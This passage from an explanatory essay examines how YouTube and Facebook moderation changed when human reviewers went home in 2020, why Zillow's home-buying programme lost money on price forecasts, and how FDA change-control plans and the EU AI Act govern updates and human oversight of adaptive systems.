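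In September 2020, YouTube started bringing back more human reviewers. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), a blog post, quotes a Financial Times report by Barker and Murphy that the software had censored too much. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, acknowledged that the machines were less precise than people. Even so, YouTube's *Managing content responsibly* reports 9.6 million removals in the first quarter of 2021, over 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Without the number of uploads or the share that reviewers checked, it is impossible to say how much of that increase came from automation.

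### Fewer removals and appeals at Facebook

According to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), the company relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. When it had fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury on both Facebook and Instagram, which it also owns, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. The company says it gave priority to the most harmful posts.

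The next table shows how many posts the company acted on, using figures from Gizmodo and from EFF, an American digital rights group.

| Category | January – March 2020 | April – June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | about 500,000 |
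| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Terrorism, Instagram | 440,000 | 380,000 |

Sending reviewers home does not fully explain the fall for suicide and self-injury, most of which happened earlier. Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019. At that rate, even taking no action at all in March 2020 would have left about 3.3 million for the first quarter, almost twice the number it reported. Something else must have caused much of that first drop. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records later changes to some figures for this category.

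The lack of reviewers also cannot by itself explain why action against child exploitation fell by half on Instagram but rose on Facebook. The two platforms are supposed to follow the same content rules. The software may have worked better on one of them, or users may have posted different material on each.

A drop in removals does not by itself show that more people saw harmful posts. Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) estimates that suicide and self-injury content received less than 0.05 per cent of views in the second quarter. This is only an upper limit, and it would have held even if the true share had doubled from 0.02 to 0.04 per cent. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) estimates that hate speech received 0.10 to 0.11 per cent of views in the third quarter. Facebook had not published an estimate for hate speech before, so this figure cannot be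 compared with one from the months before reviewers went home.

Facebook also lost much of its ability to correct mistakes. It couldn't always offer appeals, and Instagram offered none in the second quarter. EFF found that the number of posts Instagram restored after removing them for terrorism fell from about 690 in the first quarter to 70 in the second. For child exploitation, Instagram reversed 16,200 removals on appeal in the first quarter but restored only 10 posts in the second. Removals had fallen only by half, so the lack of appeals must explain most of the difference, and many innocent posts probably stayed offline.

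EFF considers appeals essential, and the Instagram figures support this. The Facebook figures are more mixed. The company restored 533,000 Facebook posts that it had removed as terrorist content in the second quarter, or 6.1 per cent of removals, compared with 3.2 per cent in the first. EFF notes that no user appeal triggered these restorations. The company can evidently correct errors on a large scale without appeals, but it did so only on Facebook and not on Instagram.

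Automated enforcement against hate speech expanded. VentureBeat reports that Facebook removed 22.5 million hate speech posts in the second quarter and that its software had found 95 per cent of them, up from 88.8 per cent in the first quarter and 80.2 per cent in late 2019. Facebook attributes the increase to improved software in several languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. But the percentage can also rise when staff act on fewer user reports. If the software finds 90 posts and staff act on 10 more that users reported, the software's share is 90 per cent. If staff have time to act on only five, the share rises to about 95 per cent, although the software has not improved.

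### Reviewers as a source of training data

Reviewers also helped to improve the software. YouTube trains its models on their decisions, and Facebook relies on people to help improve the technology that finds copies of harmful posts. When reviewers went home, the companies therefore lost a check on the models and part of the data the models could learn from.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos, of which 600 break the rules. Reviewers remove those 600 and clear the other 400, and a model trained on their decisions learns from both groups. Without reviewers, the platform removes all 1,000. If 3 per cent of the owners appeal and half of them succeed, the platform corrects 15 mistakes and the other 385 harmless videos stay down. A model that treated every uncorrected removal as a violation would learn to remove more videos like those 385, which would make its next round of training data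 worse. Neither company has reported training models this way, but a system that updated itself automatically from its own removals would have risked doing so.

The moderation figures are better evidence about the value of reviewers than about adaptation, because they don't compare a fixed model with one that kept learning. YouTube's results changed mainly because it let software act on flags that people would previously have checked, which could happen with any kind of model. Users also spent their time differently in lockdown, and nobody ran the old process alongside the new one on the same videos. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of the extra mistakes came from unfamiliar content and how many the software would have made in any month without reviewers.

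### Zillow's home-buying programme

People can also make a model's mistakes more expensive. Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. The programme, Zillow Offers, depended on forecasting sale prices several months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021, the programme lost about $304 million because Zillow had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for, according to Michigan Public (2021). It bought 9,680 houses in those three months and sold 3,032.

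That is about $31,000 for each house bought in the quarter, although some of the loss may relate to earlier purchases. Fortune (2021) suggests that Zillow was most active in houses costing between $250,000 and $500,000, for which a loss of $31,000 is between 6 and 13 per cent of the price. An error of that size matters a great deal to a company that buys thousands of houses at the estimated price, though it would hardly matter on a website that gives people a rough idea of what their house is worth.

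Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close its home-buying programme and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees. In the Zillow (2021) press release, the chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed house prices that were far less predictable than the company had expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that prices had proved too hard to forecast more than six months ahead and that the business needed too much capital. Zillow had paused the programme two weeks earlier and had previously cited shortages of labour and builders. The Truth About Mortgage's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down Because It Can’t Forecast Future Home Prices* reports that the company's letter to shareholders also listed COVID-19 and an imbalance between supply and demand.

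The market was changing quickly. In Zillow's main price range, the number of sales in May 2021 was 48 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Bank of America figures quoted by Fortune. By the autumn, growth had slowed to about 3 per cent. Part of the May increase must have been due to low sales in May 2020, when much of the country was under restrictions. A model that treated such growth as normal would have produced forecasts that were too optimistic, as DoorDash's models did.

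Faster updating might have helped, but Zillow faced a long label delay because it learned whether an offer had been too high only when it resold the house. If resale took six months and Zillow kept buying at that summer's rate, it would have bought about 19,000 more houses before it knew the result of the first purchase. Asking prices and other companies' sales would have given earlier hints, but not the resale prices of Zillow's own houses.

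According to disputed press reports, staff overrode the pricing model, which would be a different kind of failure from the one Barton described. Suppose the model forecasts that Zillow can resell a house for $300,000, staff raise the offer to $315,000, and the house sells for $290,000. Ignoring repairs and fees, the company loses $25,000, of which the override caused $15,000 and the forecast error caused $10,000. A better model could have avoided only the $10,000. An outsider can't tell from the company's total loss whether overrides or forecast errors mattered more, and would need the model's original price, the final offer and the resale price for every house.

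The case is therefore weak evidence that people should leave a model's prices alone. But people certainly decided how many houses to buy, and that decision multiplied the effect of every pricing error. At the average loss of $31,000 per house, the company would have lost about $31 million if it had bought 1,000 houses instead of 9,680. Limiting purchases until enough houses had sold to test the forecasts would have protected the company whether the model or the staff were at fault.

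### American and European rules on updates

Regulators have since had to decide which changes software may make by itself and which need a person's approval. In the United States, the FDA lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and installing them.
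3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications if it follows the protocol. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. An important change outside the plan normally needs a new application.

Under such rules, people do much of their work before a shock, when they know least about it. A plan for a model that predicts deaths in hospital could allow recalibration whenever the observed death rate moves away from the predicted one. That would work for a change like the one in New York, where correcting a single number removed most of the error. But few plans written in 2019 would have allowed for adding COVID-19 vaccination as an input.

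The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. These normally need a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. To address feedback loops, the Act also requires providers to design these learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

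This rule clearly fits a moderation model that learns from its own mistaken removals, although content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It less clearly covers a hospital model whose accurate predictions lead doctors to save patients. Retraining then lowers the model's risk estimates, but its original outputs were not biased when it produced them. A provider could meet a narrow reading of the rule and still sell a system with that fault.

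The Act also requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its outputs and to stop it. The system's designers must take account of people's tendency to trust machines too readily. If an organisation using such a system has reason to think that normal use presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend the system. These provisions are meant to allow decisions like the University of Michigan's pause, but they are of little use if an organisation has sent home the staff who oversee the system.

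None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The FDA's guidance already applies, but it offers manufacturers an option and doesn't require them to make a device adaptive or to prepare a plan for sudden change.
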